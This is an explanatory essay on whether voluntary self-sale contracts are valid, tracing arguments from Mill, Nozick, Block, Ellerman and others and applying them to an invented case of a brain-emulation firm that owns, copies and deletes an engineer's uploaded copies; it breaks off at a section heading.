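# Voluntary slavery contracts and uploaded human minds

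## What is a voluntary slavery contract, and how could an uploaded mind sign one?

A voluntary slavery contract, or self-sale contract, is an agreement by which a person makes themselves another's property, with no right to withdraw. In the standard case, the seller is a sane adult whom nobody has forced or deceived. The usual objection to slavery, that the slave never agreed to it, then does not apply, and philosophers have disagreed for more than 150 years about what other objections remain. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian liberal, thought nobody may make such a sale, while Robert Nozick, the American libertarian, thought a free society must permit it. Much of the disagreement is about whether liberty is an inalienable right, meaning one that its holder cannot give up or transfer even with real consent.

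Mill and Nozick had in mind a seller with one body and one life. A human mind running as software would differ because whoever controls the computer could copy, alter or erase the mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the phrase "voluntary slavery" for the terms on which such minds might work.

### Emulations, templates and copies

An emulation, or upload, is a working software model of a particular human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which need only match a brain's outputs. An emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the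 memory or report that it was missing, so only an emulation could remember having signed a contract.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes how an uploaded mind might be made. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. Nondestructive uploading would build the model from a scan that leaves the brain intact, but Chalmers knew of no technology that would soon make this possible.

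Once one emulation exists, making more requires only hardware. A template is the stored state of an emulation. A copy is a separate emulation that someone starts from the template; it begins with the template's memories and then has its own experiences. A short-lived task copy is one that its operator runs for a single task and then deletes. The economist Robin Hanson calls this a "spur" in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects spurs to do most of the work in an economy of emulations, many of them on tasks that take about an hour of the copy's own time.

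Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. The largest whole-brain wiring diagram so far, published in 2026, covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The largest volume of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The start-up Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that ready-made controllers in the virtual body produced the walking and grooming. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) conceded that learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Bradley and Saad (2025) judge in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that fine-grained human emulation may be decades away, if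 it ever comes, but that AI could bring it sooner by automating parts of the research.

### The assumption that an emulation is a person

The arguments about uploads and slavery rest on the assumption that an emulation thinks and feels as the original human does, and so is a person whom others can wrong. If that is false, a contract over copies enslaves nobody, because it is only a software licence.

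Chalmers argues for the assumption by imagining someone's neurons being replaced, one at a time, with artificial parts that have exactly the same inputs and outputs, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared all at once, replacing a single tiny component would have to have ended it, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, there would be people who had lost half their experience but functioned normally and sincerely reported that nothing had happened. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that consciousness stays throughout, and concludes that a full emulation would have it too. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) tentatively supported the view that conscious computer systems are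 possible in principle.

Several theorists deny that a simulated brain would be conscious. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), rely on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical machine, whatever program it runs. They argue that simulating a brain would no more make a computer conscious than simulating a giant star bends space-time around it. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that the slogan "simulation is not instantiation" does not settle the question by itself, and that a denier has to name the structure a simulated brain lacks and explain why consciousness needs it. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but it is weaker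 against Tononi and Koch, who do name a structure. The paper also grants that it has not shown ordinary digital computers to be sufficient for consciousness.

For a contract to enslave someone, the emulation only has to be a person, even if it is not the same person as the human who was scanned. Chalmers is undecided on whether it is the same person.

### What the owner of a person owns

Ownership of a human being is a bundle of rights that can be held separately. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson distinguishes the rights to control a person's actions, income and pain. He writes that people call someone a slave when another person owns all three. He then describes four combinations in which these rights have been held.

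Under *full control*, the slave decides almost nothing, and the owner uses pain or the threat of it to force particular acts. Hanson's examples include rowing a galley and picking cotton. Under *mixed control*, the slave manages the details of the work, seldom suffers deliberate pain, and keeps some leftover income, which may eventually buy freedom. This arrangement was more common in domestic service and in complex jobs, where motivation matters more. In the *debt* package, the person owes a fixed sum or a share of earnings but otherwise chooses their own job and home, and pain is used only in rare cases. In the *ransom* package, the owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates, often by converting them into a debt owed to someone better able to monitor the slave.

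Hanson thinks that full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and that the other packages are not strongly objectionable when people choose them freely. That may be right about someone who sells only a claim on future income, but it applies poorly to a self-sale, because the seller gives up all three rights and the owner then chooses the package. The sale allows an owner who starts with mixed control to switch to full control a year later.

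When the person is software, four more rights join the bundle.

A buyer who has the right to copy an uploaded worker can make as many workers as the hardware will hold. Hanson expects most emulations to fear theft of their minds for this reason, because it could lead to torture and slavery, among other things.

The right to *edit* an upload would let its owner change its will. Hanson assumes that only a limited set of tweaks would work, since brains are too poorly understood to reorganise, but an owner might only want a small tweak that made a worker more compliant. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) lists "editable" among the attractions of a future human upload, though how attractive that is depends on who does the editing.

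The right to *pause* lets an owner stop a mind for a decade without the mind experiencing any passage of time. The right to *delete* lets the owner end it. Combining deletion with copying gives the owner a power that has no precedent in human bondage. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time. An owner with such an archive could respond to a refusal to work by deleting the mind and restarting it from a copy saved before it refused, losing a few minutes' work.

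All of this could happen out of sight. Bostrom and Shulman warn that digital minds could be imprisoned, forcibly copied or murdered inside a privately owned computer. The worry also comes up among people who work on preserving brains for later revival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) mentions the danger of having one's mind run on an operating system owned by someone with different interests.

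### From a job to a sale

Hanson remarks that free workers in traditional jobs sell something close to the mixed-control package for short periods, and that they differ from slaves mainly in how easily they can change jobs. The table below therefore ranks labour arrangements by how hard they are to leave.

| Arrangement | What the worker commits | Can the worker quit? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
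| Wage job | Labour during working hours | Yes, at the cost of future pay | Notice from either side |
| Long service contract | Labour for an agreed number of years | Yes, but leaving early is a breach and may cost money | The end of the term |
| Indenture | Labour for a fixed number of years, to a master who can sell the contract on | Not before the term is over | The end of the term |
| Debt bondage | Labour until a debt is paid | Not while the debt stands | Repayment, often on terms the lender controls |
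| Self-sale | The whole person | Never | The owner's decision, or death |

A worker can quit a wage job for free, but ordinarily has to pay to leave a long service contract early. A court could instead order the worker to do the promised work, a remedy called specific performance, and the worker could then no longer quit.

People usually entered indenture in return for passage overseas or the payment of a debt. Indentured workers cannot quit or choose their master for a term of years, but they have a release date. In debt bondage, there is no release date. The worker can leave once the debt is paid, but a lender who sets both the wages and the charges for food and lodging can ensure that it never is. Peonage is the legal name for compelled labour to pay off a debt. Hanson estimates that about 0.3% of the world's people are now in slavery, mostly in forms of debt bondage. Self-sale has no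 release date or sum to pay off, and nothing the worker does can end it.

An emulation's place on this scale depends on whether it can leave in practice, as well as on the wording of its contract. A human worker can quit by walking out. A copy that runs on its employer's machines can leave only if it has other hardware to run on and the employer releases its stored state, so it could be stuck even if its contract has a generous notice clause.

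The same fact weakens the protection of contract law. Lawyers distinguish an agreement that is *void*, which was never a contract, from one that is *voidable*, which one party may cancel, and one that is *unenforceable*, which courts will not compel anyone to perform. Unenforceability is often enough to protect a human worker, because an employer cannot force anyone to work without a court order. But a firm that can pause, edit and restart its workers has little need of a court order.

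### Ana's contract

In an invented case, a firm pays an engineer named Ana 1 million dollars before scanning her brain. In return, she agrees that the firm may own, sell, edit and delete 1,000 copies of her, which works out to 1,000 dollars per copy. The agreement has no end date, and neither Ana nor any copy may withdraw from it. The scan is nondestructive, so Ana goes home afterwards with the money, and the copies receive none of it. Each copy starts up with a clear memory of reading the terms and signing.

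If the copies are Ana, she has sold herself 1,000 times. But they may be new people who share her past, in which case this is not a self-sale, because she has sold 1,000 other people.

Someone could give or withhold consent at three moments, which differ in who is asked and what would be lost by refusing.

*Before the scan*, the firm asks the living Ana. She has a lawyer, a salary and legal rights, and she can refuse and lose only the fee. But she has to guess what an upload's life is like, because she has never lived one and, on one view of identity, never will. Hanson supposes that the first people scanned would be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery, who did not expect to become slaves. He supposes that scans of the most promising young children would soon follow. A child's agreement would carry little weight. In some cases there may be no earlier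 self to ask. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation named Emma, whom a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of people who eagerly volunteered to be scanned, none of whom was Emma.

*Before copying*, the firm asks an emulation of Ana that is already running whether it may use her stored state as a template. She knows what being an emulation is like, which the living Ana could not, but she may already depend on the firm for the hardware she runs on. She would also be answering for every copy that wakes up remembering her answer, and whether copies inherit promises in this way is disputed.

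*While the copy is running*, the firm asks the copy herself for consent. She will do the work and is as well informed about it as anyone, but she is also in the worst position to refuse if the alternative is deletion. The firm may also have edited her before it asked. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. They add that consent does not reliably protect the one giving it, especially if someone has engineered that consent or if an unusually compliant individual copies itself into an "enormous exploited underclass".

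Ana's contract calls for consent only before the scan. The firm has no duty to ask any emulation anything. The case raises these questions:

- Was Ana free to make this agreement, or is liberty a right that she could not sign away?
- Can one person own another by consent at all, or does the slave's continuing ability to choose make the contract impossible to carry out?
- If a copy reached a court, would the judge treat the contract as void, voidable, unenforceable or binding?
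- Does a promise that Ana made before the scan bind a copy who remembers making it?
- Can a short-lived task copy agree in the morning to its own deletion in the evening, and may it change its mind at noon?
- Without the contract the firm would never have run the copies. If their lives are worth living, has it wronged them? Philosophers call this the non-identity problem: how an act can wrong someone who would not exist without it and whose life is worth living.
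- Suppose that a copy reports being content. Is that an adaptive preference, which is one formed by fitting one's wants to poor options, and does it count for less if so?
- Suppose instead that the firm altered the copy's mind so that it would agree. Is such engineered consent worth anything?
- If some people sign contracts like Ana's, can others afford to refuse? Unraveling is the process by which a few people's waiver of a right puts pressure on the rest, until nearly all waive it.
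- What rules could keep such contracts within bounds, and who could enforce them inside a private computer?

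## Why did Mill hold that nobody may sell themselves into slavery?

Mill objects to selling oneself into slavery in part of one paragraph in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), a book that otherwise argues for leaving adults alone. Its central claim, the liberty principle, is that society may use force or penalties against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason, though other people may advise him, plead with him or avoid him.

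The principle also covers agreements. If each person may decide what concerns only himself, several people may decide together what concerns only them. Mill does not count harm to someone who has given "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent" as a reason to interfere. Frank Lovett, in *Mill on consensual domination*, compares this to the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, that a person who agrees to something suffers no legal injury from it. Lovett therefore describes Mill's view of slavery as an exception to an exception. Society may stop people from harming others unless the victim consents, but it may still interfere if the victim consents to slavery.

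Mill argues against self-sale from liberty, treating the seller as someone disposing of "his own lot in life". Although a self-sale is a sale, he does not rely on his claim that "trade is a social act" and so falls outside the liberty principle's protection. Dale Miller, in *Principle, Pragmatism, and Piecework in On Liberty*, says Mill is inconsistent about labour contracts. Elsewhere in the book, Mill says that a ban on piecework, or pay by the unit produced, would violate the principle. *Trade Piecework and the Liberty Principle* defends him by treating a piecework deal between an employer and his existing worker as a separate agreement that concerns only the two of them. Mill's argument against self-sale does not depend on who is right about piecework.

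### The argument step by step

Mill begins by noting that in England and most other "civilised countries" of his day, a contract to become a slave was void, and public opinion would not hold anyone to it either. He then asks what justifies this limit on a person's power over his own life.

Mill starts from the reason for respecting people's choices in general. A person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable, and people usually do best when they pursue their own good in their own way. If a man takes a hard job in a mine and is free to leave, his turning up each morning is some evidence that the job is worth it to him.

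Mill argues that we let a person decide for himself in order to protect his liberty, and that selling himself into slavery defeats this purpose because he gives up all his later choices. We could presume that the position suits him only from "his voluntarily remaining in it", and once sold he is not free to leave. Mill concludes that a principle meant to protect freedom cannot include a right to be "free not to be free".

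The passage therefore contains an argument about evidence and an argument about purpose. Lovett concentrates on purpose, and recommends David Archard's *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990) for an extended discussion. Lovett reads Mill as arguing that we let people consent to harm because we value liberty, so it would be inconsistent to let them destroy their liberty by consent. If this argument works, Mill can reject the contract without claiming to know the seller's interests better than the seller does.

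Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thinks the argument about evidence is partly wrong. A slave's later conduct may be no evidence of what suits him, but he chose the sale freely, and he may have been right that it served him best. Mill has a reply in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), which Dworkin quotes. People are usually the best judges of their own interests, except when they try "to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for them far in the future. We should trust a person's judgement when it rests on present experience, but we have much less reason to trust it when he made it before having the experience and cannot reverse it afterwards.

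This reply is good, but it makes the argument a matter of degree. A former slave who sold himself again would know what he was choosing, but even he could not know how he would feel about it in twenty years.

### Other engagements, and marriage

Mill says that his reasons for rejecting slavery contracts are "evidently of far wider application." He still accepts some agreements that limit freedom, since ordinary life constantly requires them. But he holds that people who have bound themselves to each other should be able to release each other. He also doubts that any engagement, except one concerning money or money's worth, should be impossible to leave without the other party's consent.

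Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian philosopher and statesman, who thought that contracts for personal services should bind only for a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring that they want to. Mill finds this too simple, because someone who has encouraged another person to build a life around a promise owes that person something, and spouses may also have obligations to their children. He thinks these obligations matter greatly to whether a spouse morally ought to leave, but should make little difference to whether the law allows it.

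Some readers think Mill was really writing about marriage. *Mill's Libertarianism*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, points out that Mill was not worried about slavery returning through voluntary contracts, whereas strict divorce laws did make marriage a contract for life. Mauricio Pérez Salazar, in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, adds evidence from Mill's other works. The *Principles* uses marriage as its example when it warns against perpetual engagements, and *The Subjection of Women* (1869) describes the wife as "not a forced slave but a willing one". Her property generally went to her husband, and if she left, he could compel her to return.

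Against this reading, Mill says in *On Liberty* that marriage is too important to discuss "in a parenthesis" and that he mentions it only as an illustration. Marriage was probably the application he cared about most, but his argument against self-sale does not depend on it.

A post on Econlib (2012) uses the comparison with marriage against Mill. It agrees that a society is not free if it allows only marriage under coverture, the legal rule that merged a wife's rights into her husband's, but argues that a society that forbids such marriages is not free either. Mill could answer that a couple may live on those terms for as long as both like, but that he objects to the law holding the wife to them once she wants to leave.

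### Would it also forbid enlistment, vows and suicide?

Dworkin thinks that Mill's main reason for refusing the contract is to preserve the seller's ability to make future choices. He infers the principle that paternalism is justified only when it preserves "a wider range of freedom for the individual in question". He calls this principle very narrow, but it could apply widely, since a recruit gives up years of choices, a nun gives up a lifetime of them, and a person who dies by suicide gives up all of them.

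Richard Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, rejects the idea that Mill wanted to maximise future freedom. He distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Stopping a man from enlisting may leave him with more freedom over the next five years, but it takes away his autonomy today. This distinction supports letting people enlist or become nuns, but it also seems to support letting them sell themselves into slavery, which Mill wanted to forbid.

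Lovett points out that jobs, loans and children all reduce a person's freedom, and that someone who sells a painting permanently loses the freedom to dispose of it. A man might take on a large house, then a demanding job to pay for it, then expensive cars to reach the job, until he has no more freedom from interference than a slave. Lovett reports that Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher, would set a minimum level of freedom below which nobody may fall, even voluntarily. But the state would then have to check every mortgage to see whether it took the borrower below that minimum, and the slave of a kindly master might suffer so little interference that he stayed above it.

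Lovett concludes that Mill used the wrong idea of freedom. For Lovett, a slave is unfree because a master has arbitrary power over them, even if the master never uses it. Lovett calls this domination, and he thinks Mill comes closer to the idea in *The Subjection of Women*. There Mill argues that women's consent to unequal marriage does not count in its favour, because society had closed off nearly every other way to live.

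This objection is serious if Mill is adding up interferences, but it weakens his argument about evidence much less. The man with the mortgage can sell the house and resign, so his staying is some evidence that the arrangement suits him, whereas the slave's staying is no evidence because he cannot leave even a kindly master. Mill can also answer Lovett's smaller examples, because the painting falls under his exception for money's worth and children are third parties. The slavery passage explains why a single act of consent cannot justify a master's power for ever, but Lovett is still right that it does not explain why that power is bad in itself.

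The comparisons look different if we ask whether the law would force an unwilling person to continue. A nun may think that her vow binds her for life, and Mill need not object so long as the police will not bring her back to the convent. Enlistment is a harder case, because the military forbids desertion, a rule that the American libertarian Murray Rothbard counted as involuntary servitude, according to Bet On It. Mill could accept a fixed term of service, and he allowed society to make people share in the common defence, but that justifies holding a soldier for the sake of others, not merely because the soldier signed up.

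Mill's argument about purpose seems to apply to suicide, which removes all future choice, but his argument about evidence does not, because suicide leaves nobody for the law to hold against their will. Dworkin thinks that rational people would reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept an enforced waiting period, and perhaps a compulsory meeting with a board whose approval they would not need.

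### Is it paternalism?

Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty solely for that person's own good. His examples include refusing to uphold contracts for perpetual servitude, and he calls this refusal the one exception Mill makes to his own rule.

Pérez Salazar disagrees. Mill never says in *On Liberty* that the law should forbid people to become slaves, only that the contract is void, which leaves a person free to serve a master until death if he keeps wanting to. Pérez Salazar compares such contracts to gambling debts, which may be unenforceable even where gambling is legal. Lecture notes from Pomona College suggest a related reason, that members of a society may not want to help enforce wicked contracts. They could refuse on this ground even if they rejected paternalism altogether.

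Mill once went further than refusing enforcement. In an 1871 letter that Pérez Salazar quotes, he discussed the contracts under which Chinese "coolies" came to the United States bound to particular employers. Although these contracts usually ran for a fixed term, Mill called them a form of slavery. He suggested making it a crime to enter into them, since people kept doing so even where the contracts were legally invalid. Pérez Salazar justifies Mill's hostility by the effects on third parties, because bound labour would distort the market in which free workers sell theirs. This argument is not paternalistic, but it differs from the one in *On Liberty*.

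Feinberg avoids the charge differently, by accepting only soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not voluntary enough. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that the larger and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. Someone could buy a bad car on a whim, but a choice to sell oneself would have to meet a very high standard, with no pressure, factual mistakes or confused thinking.

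This would justify a long waiting period and a searching interview, but not turning everyone away, because some applicants might pass. According to Arneson, Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty also lets people give up "any or almost all" of their rights over their own future. A complete ban would need a further justification, such as the minimum level of freedom that Lovett reports.

Arneson would override a fully voluntary choice for the chooser's good, which is hard paternalism. His example is a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment he knows he would soon forget. Feinberg would have to let him do it, and Arneson thinks this shows Feinberg's position is wrong. Someone who agrees with Arneson can forbid a self-sale simply because it would ruin the seller's life. Mill could not use that reason without giving up the liberty principle.

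### Does it show only that the contract must be revocable?

C. L. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, finds Mill's argument unclear and suggests a better one. A man might sell himself into slavery and, after a few years, detest his condition. If his health is failing and he refuses to obey, the owner might go to court. If the court enforced the contract, the law would be helping the owner harm a man who is now unwilling. Ten suggests that Mill could count this as harm to others, in which case refusing to enforce the contract is not paternalism.

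Ten accepts that this does not rule out every kind of servitude, since people could still serve a master for life. He would even enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal frequently and limited what the master could demand without fresh consent. Pérez Salazar doubts that Mill would have agreed, because Mill opposed the coolie contracts.

Of these defences, Ten's seems the strongest. It proves only that the contract must be revocable, but that is enough, because someone who is free to quit is not a slave. Its weak point is that ordinary contracts also bind people who have changed their minds. Ten has to rely on the claim that being held to perpetual slavery is far more harmful than being held to an ordinary contract, which is plausible.

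Ten rejects a more radical version of the argument, from the legal scholars Donald Regan and Terry Kogan, in which a person's later self can count as a different person. On that view, a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may harm someone else, the injured man who will regret it. Ten points out that a fatal crash leaves no later self to be harmed. A helmet that turned a fatal crash into a crippling one would therefore increase the harm to others, which is absurd. Ten's own argument assumes only that the same person who once agreed now objects.

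### Ana and her copies

Mill assumes that the person who signs is the one who loses the power to choose. Ana signs, goes home with 1 million dollars and can do what she likes the next day. She has not given up "any future use" of her liberty, so his argument about purpose does not apply to her.

If the copies are other people, Mill does not need a special rule about slavery. In the paragraph after the slavery passage, he says that nobody may do as he likes with someone else's life under the pretext that "the affairs of another" are his own. He is thinking of husbands and fathers, and complains that people talk as if a man's children were literally part of him. Ana could say this about her copies with better reason than any father, but she would still collect the fee while they did the work. Mill also holds that creating a person without "the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" is a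 crime against that person.

If the copies are Ana, then each of them, like Mill's slave, remembers making one free choice and cannot make another. The evidence that the choice suited her is also weaker than usual, because Ana had never been an emulation when she signed. So on either view of identity, Mill has grounds to refuse to hold the copies to the contract.

Suppose instead that the contract bound each copy for only one day. If the copy then went free, the contract would be milder than any enlistment and would meet Humboldt's time limit. Ana could also judge one day much better than fifty years, especially if she had already spent a day as an emulation doing the same work. But if the firm deleted the copy that evening, that day would be her whole future, and she would have given up all of it, just as a man does when he sells himself for life.

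Ten's renewable contract would not protect her either. It works because the same person serves a term, learns what it is like and can then refuse another. But the firm could delete each copy at the end of her day and start the next from the original template. After 1,000 days, the firm would have received almost three years of work. Each new copy would remember agreeing to the contract but would not yet have had a chance to regret it.

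## Why did Nozick and other libertarians hold that a free society must allow it?

Libertarians who defend a right to sell oneself into slavery start from ownership. They argue that if a person owns her life as she owns her house, she may sell it, even for reasons that nobody else finds good. Mill started instead from the purpose of liberty, and concluded that a right to liberty cannot include a right to destroy it.

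Most libertarians reject voluntary slavery, as the economist Walter Block, who has defended it since about 1970, admits in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability* (Block, 2003). The only other libertarian supporter he could name was Robert Nozick.

### Nozick's few sentences

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defends a minimal state. It protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last chapter he presents this state as a framework within which people could found any community they liked, so long as everyone joined voluntarily. He then asks whether making the framework permanent would rule out some choices, since people could never switch to a society that forces everyone to live one way.

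While discussing communities, Nozick raises the comparable question of whether a free system would let an individual sell himself into slavery. He answers, "I believe that it would," and notes that other writers disagree. He adds that the system would also let a person bind himself never to make such a sale.

As Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, points out, Nozick gives no argument for this answer. But other parts of the book suggest one:

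1. Each adult owns himself, and so starts with all the rights over his own body and labour.
2. Owning something means holding a set of separate rights to decide what happens to it, within the limits set by other people's rights.
3. An owner may sell or give away any of these rights.
4. If people start from a just position and make only voluntary exchanges, the result is not unjust, however unequal it is.
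5. A person may therefore sell every right over himself, and a buyer who uses those rights does him no injustice.

Nozick comes close to concluding that a free society must allow voluntary slavery in a story about people who raise money by selling shares in themselves. They sell the right to choose their job, home, clothes and reading. Sometimes one buyer or a small group acquires everything a person has put up for sale, and the person feels oppressed. Nozick says that this domination is not unjust, though some find it intolerable. He adds that perhaps nobody in the story sells himself completely, or perhaps the protective associations, the private bodies that enforce people's rights, do not enforce such contracts. The second possibility is important because a person who had sold himself could then leave without being forced to return.

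The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) argues that critics have misread the story, which it takes as an allegory of how state power grows, and that slavery is incompatible with Nozick's view of rights as inviolable. Its reading of the story is fair, since the story ends with everyone owning one share in everyone else, Nozick's unflattering picture of democracy. But his remark about slavery comes almost fifty pages later and does not depend on the story.

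The third step in the argument is the weakest, because a right that protects someone from other people need not be one that he can sell. In *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, Layman argues that Nozick's own idea of the inviolability of persons allows us to keep self-ownership while denying that anyone may enslave any person, including himself.

### Nozick's later doubts

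Nozick seems to have later adopted a similar view. According to Layman, he said later in life that his position on self-enslavement had never convinced him, but that he could not see how to avoid it. In *My Dinner with Nozick*, Schmidtz (2024) describes a December 1999 conversation in which Nozick explained what had changed. While working on the symbolic meaning of actions, Nozick had begun to distinguish respecting freedom from standing for it. Letting people sell themselves might respect their freedom, but a nation could stand for freedom only by treating the contract as unconscionable and refusing to enforce it.

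The evidence is second-hand, and Schmidtz published this account almost 25 years after the dinner. He also recalls Nozick saying that he had left the matter as a rhetorical question, although Nozick answers it in the book. Palmer (2007), in *Robert Nozick as a Deep Philosopher and Libertarian*, reports a version Schmidtz told in 2002, in which Nozick had decided that having a right does not always include being able to give it up, and that some rights must therefore be inalienable. The two versions give different reasons, but both imply that the state should not enforce the sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that Nozick never tried to develop the views in his 1974 book further.

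The argument about symbols is weaker than the one about inalienable rights. It explains why a state might not want to send police after a runaway slave, but someone who badly needs the money from a slavery contract could object that she would lose it so that the state can make a symbolic gesture.

### The parent and the rich man

Block gives the example of a poor man whose child has a fatal disease that costs $1 million to cure. A rich man has long wanted to own the father, to order him about and even to kill him on a whim, and will pay the full $1 million. The father values his child's life more than his own liberty, so both men want the deal. But if the law treats liberty as inalienable, the father could run away the next day and the police would protect him. The rich man knows this, so he does not pay and the child dies.

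Block's general argument is that I own something only to the extent that I can sell it. In *The Case in Favor of the Voluntary Slave Contract* (Vandenberg and Block, 2022), he and Vandenberg still call the coercive slavery of the past an abomination, because it amounted to kidnapping people for life. They think it was wrong because people were forced into it, and that a contract removes the compulsion.

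The argument from ownership does not by itself establish the right to sell oneself that Block defends. Freeman (2001), in *Illiberal Libertarians*, observes that different systems of property give owners different powers. Under early common law, for example, the owner of an entailed estate could not sell it, and it passed to the eldest surviving male heir. Block can reply that such an owner lacked full ownership. But then a person who may do anything with his life except sell it still owns nearly all of it, and we need a separate reason to give him the power to sell it.

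Saving the sick child is a good reason for the contract, and a ban would harm this family. However, the example shows only that the father needs money. A long service contract or a large debt might also pay for the cure, without giving anyone the power to kill him. Vandenberg and Block also say that such agreements involve no duress or unfair circumstances, which is an odd description of a parent with a dying child. They reply that the buyer did not cause the illness and is the family's benefactor.

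A harder problem arises if the father changes his mind. Suppose he tries to leave after ten years and his owner whips him. The owner is then treating him just as a kidnapper treats a captive. Block says the slavery is still voluntary, because the father agreed to be whipped for disobedience and accepted the payment. Vandenberg and Block compare this to selling a car for 5,000 dollars. If the seller later wants the car back, the buyer may use force to keep it. They argue that if sellers could always change their minds, no contract would bind anyone.

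But keeping a car, unlike keeping a slave, does not require forcing someone to do things day after day. Freeman argues that an earlier promise does not change the fact that someone is now acting against her will. The law can also make people pay for breaking a promise without forcing them to keep it. Murray Rothbard, who thought nobody can transfer their will, proposed that a worker who had accepted 10,000 grams of gold for a lifetime's labour could leave if he returned a proportionate amount. The father in Block's example could not do this, because he has spent the money on his child.

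### Borrowing against a lifetime of work

Economists have made a related argument about credit, and *The Libertarian Case for Slavery* (Philmore 1982) quotes several of them. David Ellerman wrote the paper ironically under the pseudonym "J. Philmore", but the economists were serious.

Paul Samuelson points out in his textbook that since the abolition of slavery, the law has forbidden people to capitalise their earning power, or turn future earnings into a sum of money now. Suppose a worker will earn 50,000 dollars a year for thirty years and needs 20,000 a year to live on. At 5% interest, the other 30,000 a year is worth about 460,000 dollars today. Someone who owned a building with the same net income could sell it for that much or mortgage it. The worker can borrow much less, because a lender cannot seize her if she stops paying.

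Philmore quotes a 1921 passage in which Frank Knight describes wages as a form of insurance. Confident people take on the risks of a business and guarantee a fixed income to more timid ones. Philmore adds that a wage insures the worker only as long as the job lasts. A ban on selling a whole working life therefore prevents cautious people from buying as much security as they want, and prevents poor people from raising money on their labor, the one valuable thing they have.

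Philmore then claims that a competitive economy cannot be shown to be fully efficient unless people may sell themselves. The standard proof, by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, assumes that there are markets for everything, including labour, at every future date. The economist Carl Christ accepted that the ideal case would let people "sell or mortgage their persons", but he defended the ban because he thought people need protection from their own poor judgement. No real economy has all the markets the proof assumes, so letting people sell themselves might not make it more efficient.

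The better objection is that a lender needs security, which doesn't require owning the borrower. In *Liberalism's faux "inalienable rights" theory*, Ellerman suggests that the buyer could put the price into a bank account that pays out as the worker does the work, so that nobody would lose much if the worker left. He points out that this turns the sale into a long employment contract. The arrangement would also be useless to anyone who needed the whole sum at once. To raise a large sum in advance, a worker has to make it expensive for herself to leave, but the debt package that Hanson describes would do this without a sale of the whole person.

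At the prices in this example, even selling all her labour would raise less than half the cost of Block's cure. Block's rich man pays more because he wants to own a person, and the argument about credit does not justify letting him own one.

### Hiring people and buying them

Philmore's second argument is aimed at people who accept ordinary employment. An employer buys a worker's labour by the day or the year, and a slave-owner buys all of it at once. According to James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, this is the "only difference" between them. So anyone who thinks people may rent themselves out needs to explain why they may not sell themselves.

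The contract that Philmore defends is milder than Block's. The worker sells his labour up to retirement age in return for guaranteed food, clothing and shelter, or the equivalent in money. Philmore borrows the name "warranteeism" for it from a defender of American slavery. He then replies to the usual objections:

- *The master could kill the slave.* The contract can forbid this, and Locke, Montesquieu and Blackstone, who all condemned absolute slavery, accepted milder kinds of lifetime service.
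- *Nobody should commit themselves for life.* People do so when they marry.
- *Courts do not force people to carry out contracts.* A worker who leaves can pay damages, as with other contracts.
- *People who would sell themselves have poor judgement.* The law lets people trade freedom for security in small amounts, so it is unclear why a larger trade must be foolish.

Ellerman (1995), in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)*, explains that he wanted to show how superficial these objections were, so that readers would look for a better one. He believes a better objection is that people cannot hand over responsibility for what they do, and that this applies to employment as well as slavery. Most referees and readers apparently took Philmore's article literally, and a later article in the same journal agreed with it. John Rawls, the most prominent liberal philosopher of the time,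 only asked where Philmore had found a witticism in the introduction.

Philmore's comparison works because his worker can leave by paying damages, so the arrangement is a long service contract rather than a self-sale. Frederick notes that only a slave-owner may use force to keep the worker. This difference holds however long the contract lasts, so one can accept employment and still reject self-sale. Philmore's argument is more troublesome for people who accept fixed terms that a worker cannot leave at all, such as military enlistment.

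### Slavery for five years at a time

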